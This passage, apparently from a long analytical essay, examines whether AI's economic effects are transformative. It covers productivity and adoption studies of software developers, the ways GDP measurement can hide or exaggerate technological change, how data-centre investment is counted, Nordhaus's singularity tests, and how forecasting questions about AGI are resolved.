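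Aghion and Bunel also expect a delay while firms reorganise, and compare it with the thirty years that electricity took to raise productivity. They conclude that AI's gains should arrive in the next few years. That timing depends on counting from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put the gains in the 2050s.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat ability and adoption as separate inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute that presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030. In the "modest" scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of the cases where they could, and each use raises productivity by 35%. In the "extreme" one, it affects 50% of tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, and each use more than doubles productivity. GDP in 2030 exceeds its level without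 AI by 1.6% in the modest scenario and 32% in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only 15% a year, half of what Cotra's definition requires.

Under the simple formula, total factor productivity rises by about 0.7% over six years in the modest scenario and by about 14% in the extreme one. Combining the extreme scenario's abilities with the modest scenario's adoption gives a gain of 4.8%. If firms used those abilities in only 3% of cases, the gain would be 0.7%, the same as in the modest scenario. An economist who saw only the total gain could not tell a weak technology in fairly common use from a very powerful one that is rarely used.

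Korinek and his colleagues similarly think the small effects on jobs so far could mean that AI's effects will stay modest or that a much larger change is just beginning.

Some economists and commentators object that the formula leaves out AI's most important effect, its effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that making research more dependent on computing could double the rate of productivity growth, and that Acemoglu dismisses this in a sentence. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate may therefore be too low. Korinek and his colleagues include it, but find that it raises productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. They call this a lower bound because their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.

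### Software firms where nearly everyone uses AI

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for a small effect in places where almost everyone already uses AI, such as AI companies. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In his February interview, Amodei said AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by only 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

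These figures are consistent if writing code is a small part of the work. Suppose it took 20% of an engineer's time and AI did 90% of it instantly. That would save 18% of her time and raise her output by 22%. Patel said in the interview that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs, so the share of lines a tool writes is a poor measure of productivity.

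Patel also brought up a study in which AI made experienced developers about 20% slower, although they believed it made them faster. Amodei answered that the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous, because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. But he gave no measurements, and the developers in the study had also believed they were faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. The researchers studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review. The researchers regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools.

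Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, He et al. attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46 times. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Pull requests also became larger, and a greater share of them added features or fixed bugs, so the extra ones don't seem to be padding.

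The gain took time even though the tools were easy to get and managers were pushing people to use them. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept growing until it had roughly doubled after nine months. This supports Amodei's view that using AI well takes time. But three new models came out during the study, so better AI may explain much of the growth. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones. Perhaps AI is worse at working with old code, or older technology makes AI harder to use.

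The larger output made review a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by letting AI do more of the checking, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further, from the code to the finished product. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked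 on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. As an illustration, let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1 and equally important. At that elasticity, output is

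(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited free code from AI, the rise would be 26%. Output can therefore grow much more only if *H* increases, either because people move into the later stages or because AI does that work too.

In the interview, Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was. Demirer and his co-authors looked for it in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps had not, and a larger share of them found almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and the data excludes software that companies make for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

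In all three cases, adoption was not the main obstacle, yet the final gains were much smaller than the increase in code. This is evidence against the idea that AI's effect is small mainly because few people use it. The cases don't show whether AI is unable to do the later stages or companies haven't yet reorganized them.

### How to tell them apart

The most direct test would be to keep the model the same and see whether users' output keeps rising. If it rose for a year, users must be learning or reorganising their work. If it levelled off after a few weeks and jumped whenever a better model came out, the model's ability was the limit. Researchers tried to separate slow adoption from missing ability by estimating the effect of each model's release, but a fake release they entered in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company could get a clearer answer by choosing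 at random which developers receive a new model first.

Another test is to remove a human bottleneck and see what goes wrong. If people check AI's code because it contains mistakes, checking less of it should let more faults through. At the company studied by He et al., the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise as human review declined, which suggests that some of the review had been unnecessary. But a fault can take a long time to appear, and counts of undone changes miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

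Open-source AI projects have moved less in this direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with it.

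The Remote Labor Index tests ability separately from adoption. In its July 2026 results, the best system still failed at 84% of the freelance projects. Clients' habits and purchasing rules can't explain those failures, so Patel is clearly right that ability is missing for this kind of work.

The two men's predictions could eventually settle their dispute. Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds. If such an AI arrives and most employers still take five years to use it, Patel will have been wrong about how easily firms absorb capable workers.

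## Whether economic statistics would show a transformation

Patel and Amodei offer different reasons for AI's small effect on the economy, but official statistics could also mismeasure that effect. Statisticians leave out some of what people gain from a new technology, and they count spending on it before anyone has benefited.

### How statisticians compute real growth

Real GDP is GDP with the effect of changing prices taken out. Statisticians can't add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so they weight each good by how much people spend on it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for consumer goods. If good *i* takes a share σᵢ of all spending and its quantity grows at the rate *g*ᵢ, then real growth is

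*g* = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + … + σₙ*g*ₙ.

If people double their use of a good over a year, its use grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 69%. If the good accounts for 5% of spending throughout the year, it adds 0.69 × 5%, or about 3.5 percentage points, to economic growth. That is more than the American economy grows in most years. If the good's price has fallen so far that it accounts for only 0.5% of spending, the same doubling adds about 0.35 points.

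Competition can make AI very cheap. If people used twice as much AI every year while its price fell by three-quarters, total spending on it would halve every year, and each doubling in use would add less to measured economic growth than the one before.

### Do GDP curves hide revolutions?

Wentworth (2021) argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP largely fails to reflect technological breakthroughs. He imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, each costing $1 a unit. A much better way to make brass then cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

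Statisticians usually work with recent prices, so goods that have become cheap get little weight. Wentworth thinks this explains why American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though a smartphone in 1960, if anyone could have made one, would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's income. In his view, real GDP mostly tracks what technology has changed least, such as housing. Smooth growth in the past is therefore weak evidence that AI will advance smoothly. Even after an enormous jump in AI, statisticians would use prices from after the jump, so whatever AI had not made cheaper would dominate real GDP.

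The main objection in the comments was that many statisticians no longer work this way. The United States switched to "chaining" in 1996, as Wentworth acknowledges, and a commenter, Bethel, pointed out that nearly all OECD countries have done the same. Chaining measures growth from each period to the next using both periods' prices, then multiplies the results together. For the apples and brass, the American method gives the geometric average of the two answers, √(3 × 1.36), so measured output about doubles.

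The choice of method matters much more over longer periods. Suppose a good starts at 5% of spending and its quantity doubles every year for ten years, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. Its price more than halves each year, so its share of spending falls steadily to 0.5%.

| Prices used | Real GDP after ten years |
|---|---|
| Those of the first year | 52 times as large |
| Those of the last year | 0.5% larger |
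| Chained | 21% larger |

Chaining counters much of Wentworth's argument, because the good's early growth is counted at the weight the good had when it was still expensive. But the good still loses weight as people spend less on it, which is why Wentworth thinks his conclusion holds over long periods.

It may not be a flaw that goods lose weight in GDP as they get cheaper. Another commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy today at any price. One day it will sell for a few dollars, and people's lives will hardly have changed. If an extra unit of something is worth little to people, it should arguably count for little. Wentworth accepted that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure well-being, but thought it would show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell rejects even that use, because if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, output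 at the old prices would soar even though the only change would be free orange juice.

The commenter maximkazhenkov gave an example closer to what people expect of AI, a pill that adds 30 healthy years to everyone's life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a great deal as more people buy it. If it costs almost nothing from the first day, it adds little to GDP and might even lower it by putting much of the healthcare industry out of business. The commenter concluded that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". That is a little too strong, since a sudden fall in the cost of building houses would still raise GDP if people kept spending heavily on houses. But a sudden change could easily affect GDP less than a gradual one of the same size.

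### Trammell's string quartets

Philip Trammell, an economist who works with Epoch AI, thinks GDP has a deeper problem than the choice of prices. He doubts that it could show which of two possible futures would be better, though he agrees that it is a good guide to which of two countries is more prosperous and to whether a country is better off than it was a century ago.

In his main example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. When people spend half their money on music, real growth is 3%. As food becomes so plentiful that more of it is hardly worth having, people spend nearly all their money on music, and growth falls towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but their real GDP is lower than it would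 have been.

If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall further. People would have the same food as if nobody had ever invented quartets, but real GDP would be lower. The figure therefore depends on an economy's history as well as its current output.

This can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides their money in the same proportions however rich they are, which economists call common, homothetic preferences. In reality, a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his budget on basic food than a hungry person does. Better data would not help, because the quartets cause the same problem even when statisticians know every price and quantity exactly.

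If AI made one kind of good after another almost free while inventing new kinds, people could keep moving their spending to whatever was still scarce, and measured growth might never rise sharply. Trammell thinks books already work a little like this. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. His examples show that GDP and prosperity can diverge, but not how far they have done so.

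Trammell does not rule out explosive growth. If robots could build everything, including more robots, the economy could grow about as fast as they could copy themselves. As an example of fast reproduction, he notes that an octopus can have 250,000 offspring in a year. But he also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth below ten times its present rate. Overall, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, although he thinks machines will probably automate everything eventually. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also uses a tenfold threshold, so by his estimate AI could quite easily take over all production without clearly meeting her definition.

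### Value without a price

Free chatbots raise a simpler problem, because GDP includes what people pay for subscriptions but not what free users gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and other economists have tried to include such gains in a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits"). They ask people how much money they would accept to go without a product for a while. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the usual problem of valuing new goods, but not the problem of the quartets.

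Leaving the value of free services out of GDP can make AI's effect look smaller than it is, but it would not hide an industrial revolution. If 100 million Americans use a free chatbot and each would want $50 a month to give it up, their benefit is worth $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion. That benefit would have to be 500 times as large to equal everything GDP already includes.

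The answers to such surveys also depend on what alternatives people would still have. Someone might give up one chatbot for almost nothing if she could switch to another, but want a lot of money to give up all of them. Economic historians had the same difficulty in valuing railways, because the value depended on how good the canals would have been.

AI can also move work out of the market. If a woman uses a chatbot to prepare her tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, she is better off, but GDP is $300 lower unless the accountant finds other paid work. Trammell makes the familiar comparison with cooking, which adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home. An AI that made people much more self-sufficient could improve their lives while lowering GDP.

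### Data centres before their benefits

GDP includes the cost of a new data centre in the year a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Building enough data centres can therefore make AI appear to be transforming the economy even when it has changed very little for its users.

Several commentators thought this was happening in 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half of 2025*, reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that the economy would hardly have grown in those six months without information-processing equipment and software, which made up only 4% of GDP. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related investment had added 1.1 percentage points to growth.

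These estimates can mislead because American companies import much of the equipment. ColoradoBiz quotes an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, American GDP rises by about $500, because the rest of the price pays for something produced in China. Similarly, if a company spends $10 million on servers and $8 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $10 million, but GDP rises by only $2 million because statisticians subtract the imports. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, so the correction is large.

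Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, made this correction for the first three quarters of 2025. Technology investment appeared to add more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted imported technology. The corrected contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Consumer spending added more than that in all three quarters.

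Other economists reached quite different figures for the same year. Rubinton and Patro (2026), who study the same investment boom in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, estimated its contribution at 0.97 percentage points for the first three quarters, according to O'Trakoun (2026) in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. That was 39% of all growth, which Rubinton called probably the maximum. Gizmodo quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, who put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero", largely because of imports. Nobody can measure the contribution exactly, because the national accounts have no line for AI and put office computers in the same category as servers full of AI chips.

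The boom continued into 2026. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) try to track it with public data in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve. They estimate that spending on AI accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points if they had not subtracted 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

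Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year, GDP stays higher than it was before the boom, but the spending adds nothing to next year's growth. A country could have a year or two of fast growth from building AI data centres, then return to ordinary growth even if it kept building at the same pace.

Statisticians may also have undercounted the boom. Fortune (2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Only $45 billion of that, or about 0.1 points a year, appeared in the official figures. One possible reason, according to Carpinelli and her co-authors, is that statisticians sometimes record AI servers as inputs that a company uses up rather than as lasting equipment.

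Once a data centre opens, it can add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year, so a rack that stays fully rented earns back its installation cost within a year. They therefore expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

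Even these sales are not clear evidence that AI is useful to the rest of the economy. When an AI company rents chips to train its next model, statisticians can count the cost as investment in research, so GDP rises again before anyone has used the new model. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, while a carmaker's is an input that raises the carmaker's own contribution to GDP only if it helps the company produce more or better cars or spend less on other inputs.

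### Crediting AI with a rise in productivity

Productivity is a better sign than investment that AI is helping people work, but a rise in productivity can have many causes. The Economic Innovation Group pointed out that the recent pickup in American productivity began before many firms were using generative AI. Soto and colleagues compare industries, as Bick and his co-authors do, but sort them by how much of their work AI could affect. Finance and information are in the top group, and construction and hotels are in the bottom one. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap would be early evidence of an effect from AI, though the most exposed industries might have pulled ahead anyway.

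The way statisticians measure services makes the comparison harder. They often estimate a service industry's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose AI lets law firms write contracts in half the time, and competition forces them to halve their prices. If they write as many contracts as before, their revenue halves, but their output is unchanged and their output per hour doubles. Statisticians will measure this correctly only if their price index captures the price cut. Otherwise, they will find that output halved and output per hour didn't change.

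How a firm gets AI also affects how statistics count the gains. A bank that buys its own servers adds to its capital stock, so part of any improvement is attributed to the extra equipment. If it pays for a chatbot instead, more of the improvement may count as total factor productivity. In both cases the gain appears under banking, and the accounts don't attribute it to AI. Firms that are reorganising around AI can also look less productive than they are, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

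### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear across the economy if an "economic singularity" were near, meaning a point at which computers and AI become so productive that growth keeps speeding up. He reasoned that if machines can replace workers easily enough, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines as the machines get cheaper. Eventually the supply of workers no longer limits production, including the production of more machines.

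Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first circulated in 2015 and was published in 2021. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated some of them to July 2026. The Stanford tracker tests for a transformation at least as significant as the industrial revolution but much faster, so its sense of "transformative AI" is close to Karnofsky's.

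| What should happen before an explosion | What Nordhaus found | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Neutral evidence |
| Owners of capital receive nearly all income | Their share was rising by about 0.5% a year | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices fell slowly, except for computers | Not tracked |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Not tracked |
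| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over 100 years to dominate | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Most of his tests failed, and the two with trends toward a singularity suggested it was at least a century away. But those estimates assume that the trends continue at the same pace, while a growth explosion is by definition a change of pace. A commenter on the forum post thought the tests counted against an early singularity, but still gave it a meaningful probability.

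The Stanford researchers track 12 indicators, including several that Nordhaus did not use. They found strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and they saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were among the neutral indicators. Real interest rates and electricity generation were among those with mild evidence. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save.

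For each indicator, the researchers simulate how much it would normally vary if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They call the evidence mild if the latest value is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and strong if it is higher than 95%. The scores need some care because chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in these categories on average, compared with the six that the researchers found.

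A larger problem is the choice of 2010, which lets a series score highly just by continuing an earlier rise. The researchers chose this method partly to count persistent trends as evidence. Their two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, both continue upward trends that began long before ChatGPT. These trends are consistent with a slow approach to an automated economy, but they are not evidence that AI has sped it up.

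The researchers also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because they were unsure whether a transformation would raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the researchers expect each machine eventually to produce so much that output grows faster than capital. If economists can't agree on the direction, the ratio isn't useful as a warning sign.

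### Which transformations GDP would show

Real GDP would show a transformation in which AI produced far more of the things people keep paying for, such as housing, medical care and energy. If this continued for several years, growth would be too fast to be explained by imports or price-index errors. GDP would be a poor guide if AI mainly made things free, helped people do more for themselves or kept inventing new goods whose output grew slowly. It might show nothing if the change were in who holds power, as Kokotajlo fears.

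Other figures can help with particular questions. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to estimate how fast people are using up physical resources. He would judge how well off people are becoming by combining interest rates with the value people put on staying alive, which they reveal when they pay for safety or accept dangerous work. Soto and his co-authors would look for early effects on jobs in unemployment among young workers, and in layoffs and vacancies in the industries that use AI most, because firms may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone.

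Counting results directly would also help. If AI were transforming medicine, more new treatments would pass clinical trials and people would live longer. If it were transforming construction, builders would finish more homes per hour of work. These counts don't depend on how statisticians weight cheap goods against expensive ones, though someone would still have to work out how much of the improvement was due to AI.

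## How forecasters have turned the idea into questions that can be settled

Forecasters have to choose how to measure AI's effects before seeing them, whereas someone who counts new treatments or finished homes can choose afterwards. Forecasters do this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a monthly survey of experts, explains that if a question is ambiguous, two people who disagree can both claim afterwards that they were right. Even careful wording can fail. The survey's organisers dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because so many people misread it.

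A clear question can still be a poor test of whether AI is transformative. Its threshold may be arbitrary, or something other than AI may push the measured figure past it. The answer may come too late to be useful. People with a stake in the result may be able to influence it, and the answer may depend heavily on who judges it.

### What machines could do

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

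AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. An occupation can be automatable while people still do all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, therefore misreads the question when it describes full automatability as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

The word "every" weakens both questions. If machines could do everything except restore old violins, the world would have changed enormously, but the answer would still be no. Nobody is responsible for deciding when machines can do the last task, either. The surveys are more useful for tracking opinion, because AI Impacts changes the questions very little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical to those of the year before. Other researchers reworded the definition for a 2019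 follow-up, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this limits comparison with their results.

AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, which are easier to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers collectively gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, though a system could do that without transforming anything.

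Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts, tries to make general ability testable by combining several exams. Its question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* is about what the site now calls "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, answer questions that require common sense, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Separate programs can't be combined to meet these requirements, so that a collection of specialist systems doesn't qualify.

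Anthony (2020) posted a harder version as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It adds a physical task, assembling a model car from a kit, and a tougher Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet with play money, describes the test as a two-hour conversation in which the judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine.

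Both sets of criteria are specific, but a developer could train a system just to pass these exams. A Manifold user who worried about this opened another market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the criteria would not deserve to be called AGI, but only seven people had traded, so the figure means little. That user will settle the market based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

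Developers can also influence how the question resolves. Metaculus will accept either a public demonstration of a weakly general system or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that they have one. If the result is disputed, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it. A company that wants to announce AGI has a reason to make such a statement, while one that doesn't may never test its best model on the required 1984 video game. The resolution date could therefore depend on what companies want to publicize as well as on what their systems can do.

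### Replacing half of the work

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. This definition sounds closer to an effect, but on its face it describes a smaller change than Karnofsky had in mind, since it doesn't require society to change as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

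Researchers surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when it would be *feasible* for AI to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They did not ask when AI would replace anyone, so their forecasts are about capability even though their definition is about replacement.

Half is also an arbitrary threshold. If AI took over 45% of paid work in ten years, few people would deny that society had been transformed just because the figure was under 50%. The share also depends on how researchers divide work into tasks, so it can change even if AI's abilities stay the same. A secretary's job could be listed as one task, "manage the office", or as 30 smaller ones, of which AI can do 20.

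Replacement that has already happened ought to be easier to measure. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, and another 6% said they had moved into a job that AI had created. The poll leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another, so the true share of people who lost jobs may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach half of all work.

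The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has also forecast depth of use. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. Members of the public predicted 10%. The share was 5.3% in August 2026, according to Harvard's tracker. If these figures are comparable and the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points a year, it will be only about 8% at the end of 2030, short of the experts' forecast.

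The experts may have been too cautious about capability at the same time. Only 23% of them predicted that AI would saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, but Epoch declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The same person could easily have expected capability to advance too slowly and use to spread too fast, which is a good reason not to treat forecasts of capability as forecasts of use.

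### Growth above a fixed rate

Questions about growth can be settled with official statistics, but choosing the threshold is difficult. Karger and colleagues found that the median forecaster in each of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters usually expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. After ten years, growth of 2.5% rather than 2.0% would make the economy about 5% larger. Growth of 2.5% would count as a success for AI if the threshold were 2.3%, but not if it were 5%.

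Even a threshold of 5% could be met without transformative AI. American GDP grew by about 6% in 2021, mostly because the economy was recovering from the pandemic, so a question based only on whether growth would exceed 5% in some year would have resolved as yes before ChatGPT existed.

Averaging over a longer period reduces this problem. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on whether American productivity outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year, on average, from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson, who expects large gains from AI, bet that it will. One good year can't decide the bet, but Brynjolfsson could still win without being right about AI. Productivity has grown by more than 1.8% a year since 2022, probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI.

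A threshold of 30% growth in the world economy, the rate that Cotra's definition implies, nearly solves the problem of attributing growth to AI, since no ordinary recovery could be that fast. But AI could cause a slower industrial revolution in which growth never reaches the threshold. Still, companies would find it hard to influence the figure, which is an advantage over a test that depends on their announcements.

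### Asking whether a panel will agree

If no statistic captures the idea well, forecasters can ask a group of people to judge. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from AI companies, and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

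Under the Institute's definition, AGI must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post sets a higher standard of performance, describing AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Voters who remembered the footnote could disagree with those who remembered the main definition.

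None of these numbers is an obvious place to draw the line. A system that cost six times as much as a person would fail even if it could discover new medicines faster than any scientist. The panel can use judgment when evidence conflicts, as the results from different tests of paid work do. But forecasters then also have to predict what the panel will decide. A forecaster who thinks such a system will exist in 2040 might still say 2045 because she expects her colleagues to take five years to accept it.

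It is also unclear who those colleagues will be. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* promises monthly surveys for at least three years, but the question runs to 2100. Today's economists will mostly have retired by then, and their successors may have a different idea of what a good professional does. Because the Institute ties some payments to accuracy, a panellist might be tempted to vote for the outcome she predicted, although one vote among hundreds would rarely matter.

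Questions about other people's votes can also confuse readers. The Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid AI progress best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and the Institute's first report presented this expected share as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

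Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote does not give her a 23% chance of winning, and may think she has almost no chance. Similarly, an expert could be nearly certain that progress won't be rapid but still expect a fifth of the panel to conclude that it was. The Institute corrected the report. Its figure is still a useful measure of how much disagreement experts expect, but readers can't infer from it how likely those experts think rapid progress is.

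### The technological Richter scale

The same panel has rated AI on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. He modelled it on the scale for earthquakes, so each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and technologies at that level are about a tenth as common. Zvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes his definitions of all ten levels. The lowest is a half-formed idea in the shower, and a leading brand of windscreen wipers reaches level 5. The panel's answers are mostly about the top four:

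| Level | Silver's description | His examples | Experts' probability for AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Not given |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | 35% |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, agriculture, the printing press | 24% |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | 11% |

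In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040 and a 35% chance that it would reach at least level 9. The Institute has used the industrial revolution as an example of level 9, so level 9 is the closest match for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. From the same forecasts, a person who counts electricity as transformative would therefore report twice as high a probability as someone who requires another agricultural or industrial revolution.

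Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since the previous summer. Among experts who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. These averages are hard to interpret because each level, taken literally, represents ten times the impact of the one below. If one person expects level 7 and another expects level 9, their average is level 8, but the average of the two impacts is about five times as large as an impact at level 8. Nobody has a unit for measuring these impacts, so the scale can only give a rough ranking.

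Silver's examples show how much the ranking depends on who is judging. He put the blockchain at level 7, but respondents to Zvi's polls ranked it below level 6 inventions such as the microwave oven. Silver put nuclear weapons at level 9 partly because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, which is a judgment about their potential rather than what they had already done. If potential counts for weapons, it is hard to say why it shouldn't count for AI.

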